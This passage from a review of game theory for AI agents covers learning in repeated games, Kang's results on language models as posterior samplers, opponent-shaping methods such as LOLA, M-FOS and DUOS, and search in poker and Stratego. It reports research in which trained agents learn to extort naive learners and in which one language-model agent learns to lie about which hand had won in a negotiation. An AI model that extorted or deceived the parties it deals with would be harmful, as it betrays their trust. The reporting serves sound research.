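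Interactive POMDPs are more general. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of one agent acting on incomplete information. The interactive version adds the agent's beliefs about other agents, including their beliefs, goals and ways of choosing. It can represent an incumbent that is unsure whether the entrant knows the incumbent's costs. But if an agent considers ten models of its opponent, each containing ten models of the agent, and so on for three levels, the deepest level alone has 1,000 models, each with its own decision problem.

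### Predicting a move and predicting a response

An agent can correctly predict the other agent's next move and still choose badly. Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Each round now counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The other player uses a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the agent first defects and then defecting forever.

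An agent that predicts only the next move expects the other player to cooperate, so it defects to earn 5 instead of 3. It then earns 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. An agent that plans ahead makes the same prediction but also considers how the other player would respond to a defection. It cooperates and earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

Now suppose the other player might instead always cooperate. Permanent defection would earn 50 against such a player. If P is the probability that the other player uses the grim trigger, defecting earns 14P + 50(1 − P) = 50 − 36P on average, and cooperating earns 30 in either case. The agent should cooperate if P is above 20/36, or about 0.56.

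Both types cooperate as long as the agent does, so waiting provides no new evidence and P stays at its prior value. An agent that starts with P at 0.6 cooperates forever, and one that starts at 0.5 defects immediately. If the other player would always cooperate, the first agent gives up 20 and never finds out, as in self-confirming equilibrium. A single defection would reveal the other player's type, but if that player uses a grim trigger, it would also end cooperation permanently.

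### When forecasters reach equilibrium

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who forecast each other can end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all past actions, knows its own payoffs, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and best-responds to those beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that no player gives zero probability to something that can happen. For any small positive number ε, play then eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

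To see why the predictions improve, suppose the other player's strategy is deterministic and starts with a weight of 1/1,000 in the agent's beliefs. Each time the agent gives the actual next move a probability of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles that weight. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the weight above 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) divides the theorem's argument into two steps. First, play approaches a subjective equilibrium, which closely resembles a self-confirming equilibrium. A separate result then shows that such play is close to Nash equilibrium play.

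The second step holds even though players can still be wrong about off-path behaviour. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a version of the proof that constructs new strategies that leave the usual path of play unchanged. Under these strategies, whichever player deviates first, the others respond as that player expected, so no player has a reason to deviate. This construction was impossible in the earlier example of the broken contract because the arbitrator could not tell which firm had broken it.

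The equilibrium therefore matches what the players do, but its off-path responses come from their expectations rather than their actual policies. For example, an agent with P = 0.6 and a partner that always cooperates produce the same play as two grim triggers, which are in equilibrium, but the partner would not punish a defection.

### Limits on what players can believe

The grain of truth condition is demanding because each player's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others. Suppose each of two players believes the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to cooperate permanently. Both then defect in the first round, although each had assigned zero probability to the other defecting. Neither can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, because that would require dividing by zero.

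*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small set of strategies that avoids this problem. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, and defects from then on. The set contains a best response to any beliefs a player holds about which of these strategies it faces.

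In 1997 John Nachbar showed that richer sets can run into a contradiction. His result, as Wyeth and colleagues present it, covers a class of repeated games that includes matching pennies, the heads-or-tails game above. No set of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- Every player learns to predict the others.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
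- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the set.

In matching pennies, the first player wins by choosing the same side as the second, and the second wins by choosing the opposite side from the first. If both players are deterministic and learn to predict each other, they still cannot both win, so at least one is predicting badly or failing to act on its prediction.

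Wyeth and colleagues avoid the contradiction by dropping the third condition. They give every strategy access to a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Without it, one player could simulate another that is simulating the first, and the calculation would never end. If a program is written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle answers at random, so the program chooses each action half the time.

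The resulting set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the set. But the oracle is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can't determine how close they are. The construction therefore shows that such beliefs can exist, but not that a practical agent could hold them.

In another approach, Thomas Norman (2022) required players to predict and best-respond only along the path that play actually takes, rather than after every possible history. Kang explains that this removes Nachbar's obstacle except in what Norman calls MM* games. In these games, every player does worse by committing to any single action, to which the others respond optimally, than by best-responding to the others' most damaging mixture of actions. Matching pennies is an MM* game because a player that commits to heads always loses to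 an opponent that responds, while a player that responds to a mixture can win half the time, whatever the mixture. The prisoner's dilemma is not an MM* game, because defection guarantees a payoff of 1 in both cases.

### Agents that sample a hypothesis

Kang extends Norman's approach to language models. Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so they don't reliably pick the best action. Kang treats them as posterior samplers, which draw one hypothesis about the other player's strategy, with probability equal to their current belief in it, and play a best response to it.

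With P = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, a sampler has a 10% chance of assuming that the other player always cooperates, in which case it defects. Kang shows that if payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent draws differ, which here is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss shrinks as evidence accumulates and the draws agree more often.

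Kang proves that if all players sample and respond in this way, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium along the path it actually takes. The theorem requires each player's list of hypotheses to include the other's real strategy. Observed play must also rule out every hypothesis under which some course of action still open to the player would have different payoffs than it has against that real strategy.

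The two types in our example do not meet the second requirement, because cooperating never helps tell them apart. A sampler that draws a new hypothesis every round would first defect in round ten on average. Against a grim trigger, its expected total is about 21.6 instead of 30. Kang's theorem also assumes that players carry out the plans they select, but this sampler can abandon its plan after one round.

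Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move. Under similar learning conditions, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round, but not necessarily one that depends on later rewards or punishments. In our prisoner's dilemma, the single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 10 over the whole game, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation.

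### Testing three decision rules

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two copies played each of five games under one of three decision rules:

- Base: the model chose an action directly, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.
- SCoT, or social chain-of-thought: the model predicted the other player's next action and then chose its own.
- PS-BR, or posterior-sampling best response: the model named a strategy that the other player might be using, and a separate program simulated possible responses and chose the action.

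One of the five games was a prisoner's dilemma. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In Promo, two brands can take turns offering discounts. In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to support someone who can work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. Kang ran each combination of game and rule 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and scored rounds 190 to 200.

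The first score counted any action pair that was part of either an equilibrium of the single-round game or a chosen cooperative path. SCoT and PS-BR scored 100% in all five games. Base scored 100% in four games and 0% in Lemons.

The second test was stricter. The prompt described one cooperative strategy for each game and told the model to strongly expect the other player to follow it. Only actions on that path counted toward the score. Base and SCoT scored 0% in every game, while PS-BR scored between 99.5% and 100%.

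Kang then hid the payoffs, so that each player had to estimate them from its own noisy rewards. PS-BR still followed the cooperative path most often:

| Game | Any equilibrium: Base / SCoT / PS-BR | Cooperative path: Base / SCoT / PS-BR |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 15.0% / 72.7% |
| Promo | 100% / 70.9% / 100% | 0% / 3.6% / 75.9% |
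| Samaritan | 69.1% / 60.0% / 90.5% | 5.0% / 4.5% / 79.1% |
| Lemons | 94.5% / 100% / 100% | 10.0% / 5.0% / 75.0% |

Kang attributes the difference to planning ahead. This explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation makes sense only because of later rounds. It doesn't fit Battle of the Sexes, where each player's action on the cooperative path is the best response to the other's action in that round. An agent that correctly predicted the other player's next move would follow the path without planning beyond that round. SCoT's score of 0% in this game must have another cause, such as wrong predictions.

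The results also provide little evidence about whether the language model itself can plan, because under PS-BR a separate program does the planning. The prompt even suggests which strategy to name. A useful control would give that suggestion directly to the planning program and leave out the language model. If the scores stayed the same, that would indicate that the model's inference did not produce the cooperation.

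### How well the assumptions fit language models

The theorem assumes that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kang cites research suggesting that language models do something similar when they learn from examples in a prompt, but also cites studies in which models' stated probabilities often didn't match their decisions. The experiment's prompt also departs from Bayes' rule for a fixed strategy, because it tells the model that the opponent may have changed strategy and that recent rounds deserve more weight.

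The requirement that the list include the opponent's real strategy is harder to satisfy. Kang checks the theorem's conditions for short lists of eight strategies, assuming that the opponent follows the cooperative one exactly. But in the experiment, the opponent was another copy of the same system, which could name a different strategy every round. Kang points out that even an adaptive opponent has one overall strategy, a fixed rule for responding to each history. That rule would be far more complicated than "cooperate until the other player defects", however, and it may not be on the list.

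Kang also leaves "always cooperate" and similar strategies off these lists, because an observer who saw only cooperation could not tell them apart from the strategy that punishes defection. The exclusion makes the proof work, but the excluded case is realistic. A company negotiating with an unfamiliar AI agent may well not know whether the agent would retaliate, and a long record of cooperation would not settle the question.

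Finally, the theorem guarantees only that play eventually comes close to equilibrium, not how soon. In the doubling calculation above, an agent that starts with a weight of one in a billion on the true strategy could make 29 bad predictions instead of nine. A negotiation may end before then, or the other company may replace its agent with a new model, which could make much of what the first agent has learned out of date.

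## Training experiments: agents that shape how others learn

A response that always lowers an agent's immediate payoff can still raise its total over the course of training, because other agents learn from it. In the entry game, fighting an entry always leaves the incumbent 3 worse off than sharing. But suppose the entrant starts out entering half the time and, after each game, changes its probability of entry, p, by 0.01 times the slope of its expected payoff with respect to p. If the incumbent always fights, the slope is −1 and entry stops after 50 games. If it always shares, the slope is 2 and entry becomes certain after 25. On average, the fighting incumbent has the lower total for the first 35 games, but it overtakes the sharing incumbent in the 36th and eventually earns 4 per game instead of 2.

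Game theorists call a player that commits to a strategy first a leader, and a player that responds to it a follower. The incumbent can lead here because its policy stays the same while the entrant's changes. The incumbent's advantage depends on facing an agent that learns a policy from its rewards. An entrant that used backward induction would ignore the fights and keep entering, as in the chain-store game.

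Agents miss this advantage if they treat the other's policy as fixed, as the two firms did in the earlier gradient calculation. Researchers call such agents naive learners. They use opponent-shaping methods to look for the advantage.

### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an influential shaping method. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next learning step and calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter that step.

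In the entry game, let f again be the probability that the incumbent fights, and let a be the entrant's step size. The entrant's next update changes p by Δp = a(2 − 3f). The incumbent's return after that update is approximately

4 − 2p − 3pf + Δp × (−2 − 3f),

where −2 − 3f is the slope of its return in p. The incumbent then works out how this total changes with f. The first part gives the ordinary slope, −3p. In the second part, raising f changes Δp at a rate of −3a, which adds (−3a) × (−2 − 3f) = a(6 + 9f). The LOLA slope is therefore

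−3p + a(6 + 9f).

At p = f = 0.5 this equals −1.5 + 10.5a, so LOLA favours fighting if a is above about 0.14.

This calculation treats −2 − 3f as constant even though it also depends on f, a simplification that Foerster and colleagues make in the general rule. Accounting for that dependence would change the extra term to 18af and raise the threshold to about 0.17. The difference is largest near f = 0, where LOLA adds 6a in favour of fighting and the fuller calculation adds nothing. There, a slight threat deters some entry, but the incumbent also has to fight an entrant that is about to enter more often, and the two effects cancel.

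If both firms start at 0.5 and use a step size of 0.2, it takes seven updates for a LOLA incumbent to become certain to fight entry and for a naive entrant to stay out. With a step size of 0.1, the incumbent gives up the threat, the entrant comes in, and the two share the market.

If the entrant also uses LOLA, its slope gains a term of 9bp, where b is the incumbent's step size. This term favours entry because an incumbent that faces more entries learns faster to stop fighting. With step sizes of 0.2, two LOLA firms that start at 0.5 end up with entry and sharing, so the incumbent loses its advantage when the entrant shapes it in return.

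Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation earned each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

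Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order LOLA agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. The table gives the average reward per round of the learner in each row:

| Learner | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA does best against both opponents, so neither player gains by switching from it to one of the other two rules. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent using a broader search could exploit it.

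These agents had exact access to each other's policies and payoffs. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate the other's policy from its moves.

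### Extortion over many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that LOLA is short-sighted. In the entry game with step size a = 0.01, LOLA's extra term at p = f = 0.5 is only 0.105, far too small to offset the ordinary slope of −1.5. Yet at this step size, a player that always fights makes up its losses within 36 games.

The M-FOS method treats a long series of the opponent's updates as a single larger game. In each move of the larger game, M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game, and its reward is whatever that policy earns in the episode. The opponent learns from the episode, and then M-FOS chooses again. By trial and error over many such series, M-FOS learns which sequences of policies earn high rewards, without a formula for how its opponent learns. It still learns at the level of policies, but its total reward includes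 the effects of changing the opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later simplified the method for more complex games.

Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1, one extortion strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

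- 11/13 after mutual cooperation
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 after mutual defection

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's average reward over a long game exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player earns 1 by always defecting and 1.91 by always cooperating, in which case the extortioner earns 3.73. A learner that tries to increase its own reward therefore learns to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more from this than it does.

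A shaper that keeps changing its policy can do even better. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS to adjust an agent's policy after every match, using only what the agent had seen and earned. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive learner's cooperation rate rose from about half to 92.9%, while DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds. DUOS earned an average of 3.96 per round. The learner averaged 0.90, less than mutual defection would have given it.

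Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the beginning, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's earlier cooperation therefore depended on the order in which DUOS changed its behaviour, not on its final policy alone. An opponent model that included only DUOS's current policy would leave out that order.

### When the other agent is also a shaper

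When two LOLA agents meet, their assumptions are inconsistent because each treats the other as a naive learner even though both are shaping. Second-order LOLA models a LOLA opponent correctly but has the same problem against a copy of itself. Lu and colleagues avoid this regress by letting two M-FOS agents learn against each other in the larger game. They begin training with naive opponents and gradually replace them with M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits the naive learners it trains against, but two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn reciprocity.

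An agent that has trained only against naive learners can do badly against another shaper. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament that included Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each earns 3. If one goes straight, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both go straight, they earn nothing. M-FOS and SHAPER, a simplified version of M-FOS, each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, which had learned to swerve. Against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26, because each had learned to go straight until its opponent swerved, so both kept going straight.

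DUOS did better against copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. But 40% of its training was against itself, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of both rewards. This removes much of the incentive to exploit the other copy, so the result doesn't show that the copies would have cooperated if each had been trained only on its own reward.

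Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, builds reciprocity into the learning rule, so the agent learns to help when things have gone well for it and to retaliate when they haven't. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the action's advantage for the other agent multiplied by a weighted sum of the learner's own recent advantages. Suppose a concession has an advantage of −0.5 for the learner and 1 for the other agent. If the weighted sum is 1, the total is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the concession becomes more likely. If the weighted sum is −1, the total is −1.5, and the concession becomes less likely.

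Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this method's original result for the prisoner's dilemma in any of six runs. They had rebuilt the method themselves because its inventors had released no code for that experiment. Missing details may explain the failure, since the original paper doesn't give the payoffs it used. The method has worked with language models, as described below, but those experiments were by a team that includes three of its inventors.

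### Cooperation from a mixed pool of opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents could learn to cooperate without special mechanisms for shaping how others learn. They drew on a 2025 paper by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues about learning-aware policy gradients, which train agents over periods long enough to include several of their opponents' updates. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents first learn extortion by playing against naive learners, and when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training therefore needs both kinds of opponent.

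Weis and colleagues replaced the naive learners with agents that adapt during a single game. These agents use in-context learning, in which a network with a memory changes its behaviour as it sees more of its opponent's moves, even though its weights stay the same.

Their agents were small recurrent networks playing a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, mutual defection earned 0, and a lone defector earned 2 while its partner lost 1. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiment. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

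The researchers trained agents with two methods. In A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not look ahead. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network is trained to predict the coming actions and rewards. Before each move, a PPI agent simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Across ten random seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

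Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

- The researchers told agents whom they were facing, giving them the exact probabilities of a fixed opponent or a marker for another learner.
- They removed the fixed opponents, so that agents trained only against another learner.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to infer their opponent's strategy as they play. An agent that knows it faces another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game and its opponent has no adaptation to exploit. The second comparison is harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C, because the researchers also removed the fixed opponents from the games they used to prepare the PPI network.

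They then separated the process into steps. First, they trained a PPI agent only against the fixed opponents. It learned to recognise an opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a game. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using its opponent's tendency to adapt to get more cooperation than it gave. Finally, they took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then from one game to the next as their weights changed.

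The last step is possible because each copy of the extortion strategy described above rewards its partner for cooperating. If both copies can still learn, each therefore has a reason to cooperate more. They would eventually defect forever if neither changed.

With A2C the last step was less reliable. The agents initially moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier mixed-pool result by Meulemans and colleagues, though they had to reconstruct the method themselves because its code was not released. The earlier experiment used a different training method, so the failure doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

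The cooperation also departs from backward induction, which leads to defection in every round of a 100-round game, just as it leads to sharing in every city of the chain-store game. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and consider the approximation adequate for networks this small. A more capable agent that kept track of the rounds might learn to defect near the end, and its partner might then learn to defect slightly earlier.

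### Language models that learn from each other

Two 2025 experiments applied opponent shaping to language models. In both, researchers continued to train the models on rewards from repeated games, so the models' weights changed during the experiment.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts M-FOS to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In the resulting method, ShapeLLM, the shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and the number of times each outcome has occurred. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent, a naive learner using the same base model, updates its weights after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, based on its total reward, so its training takes the opponent's updates into account.

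In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners both ended up defecting and earned 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five seeds. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. In repeated matching pennies, where naive learners roughly broke even, the shaper won almost every round. As a control, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of earlier moves, but the extra information was not enough to produce these results.

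The opponent received a reward of 0.10 but could have received at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned a best response. It may have almost stopped trying defection and so never discovered that defecting would increase its reward, much as an entrant that stays out of a market never discovers that the incumbent would share it.

The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players choose it, while hunting a hare is safe. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, and the average reward across all pairs was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair chose stags and each player received a reward of about 3.96.

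Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, and all the models became greedy. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight seeds.

In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players negotiate over how to divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. When both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, with an average value of 27.5 per round. If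 they tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50.

Piche and colleagues compared the Advantage Alignment agents with greedy agents, trained on their own rewards, and cooperators, trained on the sum of both players' rewards:

| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
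| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and cooperated fairly well with each other, but they took some advantage of agents that always cooperated.

The researchers then froze an agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to misstate which hand had won, and the larger model accepted the false claims. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment agent had a leader's advantage like the incumbent's in the entry game, but it led to an outcome that was good for both agents. Its policy was fixed, so it shaped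 the new agent without any further learning of its own.

Training was not fully reliable, however. Two of the eight seeds ended in greedy behaviour, and when the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's advantages during training, which a company is unlikely to have for a competitor's agent. ShapeLLM doesn't need them, but Garcia Segura and colleagues tested it only on one small model choosing between two actions. Neither experiment shows how easily an opponent could shape the much stronger models that companies now use as agents. If an agent's weights stay fixed after release, an opponent can shape it only through its memory, its prompt, or later training on records of its interactions.

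### Larger games and more agents

With only two agents, each strongly influences what the other learns. If the entrant instead meets one of ten incumbents at random in each game and can't tell them apart, its slope depends on the average of their fighting probabilities, so each incumbent has only a tenth of its former influence. The extra LOLA term shrinks to a(6 + 9f)/10, and at p = f = 0.5 the entrant's step size would have to exceed 1.43 for fighting to look worthwhile. Any incumbent that did fight would also be taking a loss to protect the other nine.

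Complex games make shaping harder even for two agents. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler form of DUOS that could only rescale an ordinary learning step. This version learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so it behaved like a naive learner. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets an opponent's beliefs instead of its network's parameters. This improved behaviour in controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on the accuracy of the agent's value estimates and the size of its learning signals.

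*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tested Advantage Alignment with more agents in InvestESG, a simulation of climate investment over 100 years. Companies decide how much to spend on reducing a shared climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. With the default settings, even strong incentives for green investment made no difference to the outcome, so the researchers made companies' climate spending 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and shared interests.

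With five companies and three investors, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without green incentives. In tests with different numbers of agents, using ten seeds per setting, it kept total wealth high with up to ten agents. Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors.

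It is not clear how much of this came from shaping. The ordinary learners spent more on the common good than the Advantage Alignment agents and reached the same level of climate risk, whereas selfish agents in a social dilemma should spend too little. The Advantage Alignment agents spent mainly when the risk was rising, so part of their success may come from better timing. Duque and colleagues also show that errors in value estimates early in training push the method towards maximising everyone's reward, whether or not the agents reciprocate. All the companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one network, as did all the investors, so no company had to influence a rival that was learning separately.

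## Game-playing programs that search through opponents' replies

Many game-playing programs combine a trained policy with an explicit search through possible moves and replies. Researchers have found that a chess network that plays without search can do some of this look-ahead internally. An explicit search needs a rule for choosing the opponent's replies, and its results can be badly wrong if a real opponent replies differently.

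### One network for both sides

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For each position, its network produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the game's result. The probabilities and the value guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a game tree one simulation at a time.

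Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score at each point:

Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is the move's average value in earlier simulations, p is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. Move A has p = 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.17. Move B has p = 0.4, 20 tries and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.24 and the search tries it next. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the average value of each move that led there. In competitive play, the program then typically chooses the move it has tried most often.

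AlphaZero uses the same formula to pick the opponent's moves, with values counted from the opponent's side, so it models the opponent as a copy of itself. This is fairly safe in chess and Go. With enough simulations, both sides' moves approach the best ones, as in backward induction. These games are also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a move that holds up against the best reply does at least as well against a worse one. The entry game is not zero-sum, and an entrant that expects the incumbent to share because it would do so itself loses 1 if the incumbent fights out of spite.

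Even in Go, the search is never complete, and the network's estimates determine which moves it explores. Suppose the opponent has a winning reply to which the network assigns a probability of 0.001 and a value 0.3 lower than that of the obvious reply. With the exploration constant c set to 1, the search must visit that position about 92,000 times before it tries the winning reply.

### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

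A small betting game shows what goes wrong when players have private information. Two players each put 1 in the pot. The bettor receives a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and the caller doesn't see which. If the bettor checks, a strong hand wins the pot and a weak one loses it. If the bettor adds 1 to the pot, the caller can fold and lose 1, or call and win 2 against a weak hand or lose 2 against a strong one.

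Suppose a bettor always bets with a strong hand. If the bettor never bluffs with a weak hand, the caller loses 2 by calling. If the bettor always bluffs, half of all bets come from weak hands, and calling breaks even on average. The caller sees the same bet in both cases, so this position has no single value. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a decision's value depends on what the players did earlier and on what they would have done with other hidden information.

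In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with a third of its weak hands. Three quarters of bets then come from strong hands, and the caller loses 1 on average whether it calls or folds. The caller calls two thirds of the time, so a weak hand loses 1 on average whether it bluffs or checks.

A search that treats the bettor's policy as fixed cannot find this calling rate. Calling and folding have the same value against that policy, so the search might always fold. A bettor that noticed could then bluff with every weak hand and win 1 each time. Poker players therefore need to choose how often to take each action, whereas a chess player can safely make the best move every time.

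### Public belief states in poker

Poker researchers dealt with the first problem by redefining a position as a public belief state, which combines the information all players share with the probabilities of each player's hidden cards, given everyone's policies. In the small game, the state after a bet is "a bet of 1, and the bettor has a strong hand with probability s". For the player facing the bet, calling is worth 2 − 4s and folding is worth −1, so the state has a definite value, the larger of the two.

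ReBeL, a 2020 poker program from Facebook, trained a value network on such states and searched through them much as AlphaZero searches through board positions. The calculation assumes that everyone knows how often each player would bet with each possible hand, but not which hand that player holds. Since a real opponent doesn't reveal these betting frequencies, the program uses the policy that its own search computed for that player.

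The caller can't work out how often to call from the state's value alone. A program can find the frequency by re-solving the rest of the game under a constraint. It records how much the opponent would earn with each possible hand against the program's existing strategy, then looks for a new strategy that lets the opponent earn no more with any of those hands. In the small game, the opponent earns 5/3 with a strong hand and −1 with a weak hand against the equilibrium strategy. If the caller calls with probability x, the opponent earns 1 + x by betting a strong hand and 1 − 3x by betting a weak one. The limit for the strong hand requires x to be at most 2/3 and the limit for the weak hand requires it to be at least 2/3, so the search finds the right frequency, 2/3.

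DeepStack and Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, both re-solved parts of the game during play. Their strategies limit what any opponent can gain, so the programs don't need an accurate model of a particular person, but they may win less from a weak player than a program that had learned that player's habits.

Pluribus extended search to six-player poker and beat professionals in 2019. It searched only a limited distance ahead and assumed that each player could then choose among four ways of continuing: a strategy computed in advance, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. It therefore gave a lower value to plans that worked only if the other players kept to one strategy. Equilibrium play doesn't guarantee a player against losses when there are more than two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's approach is its results in play.

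All these programs have to track the probabilities of the possible hands. Sokota and colleagues point out that this is feasible in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, but that the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information.

### Stratego: sampling what is hidden

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights. Because there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), played directly from its trained policy without search. It reached expert level but was weaker than the best human players. According to Sokota and colleagues, it won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, where most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it.

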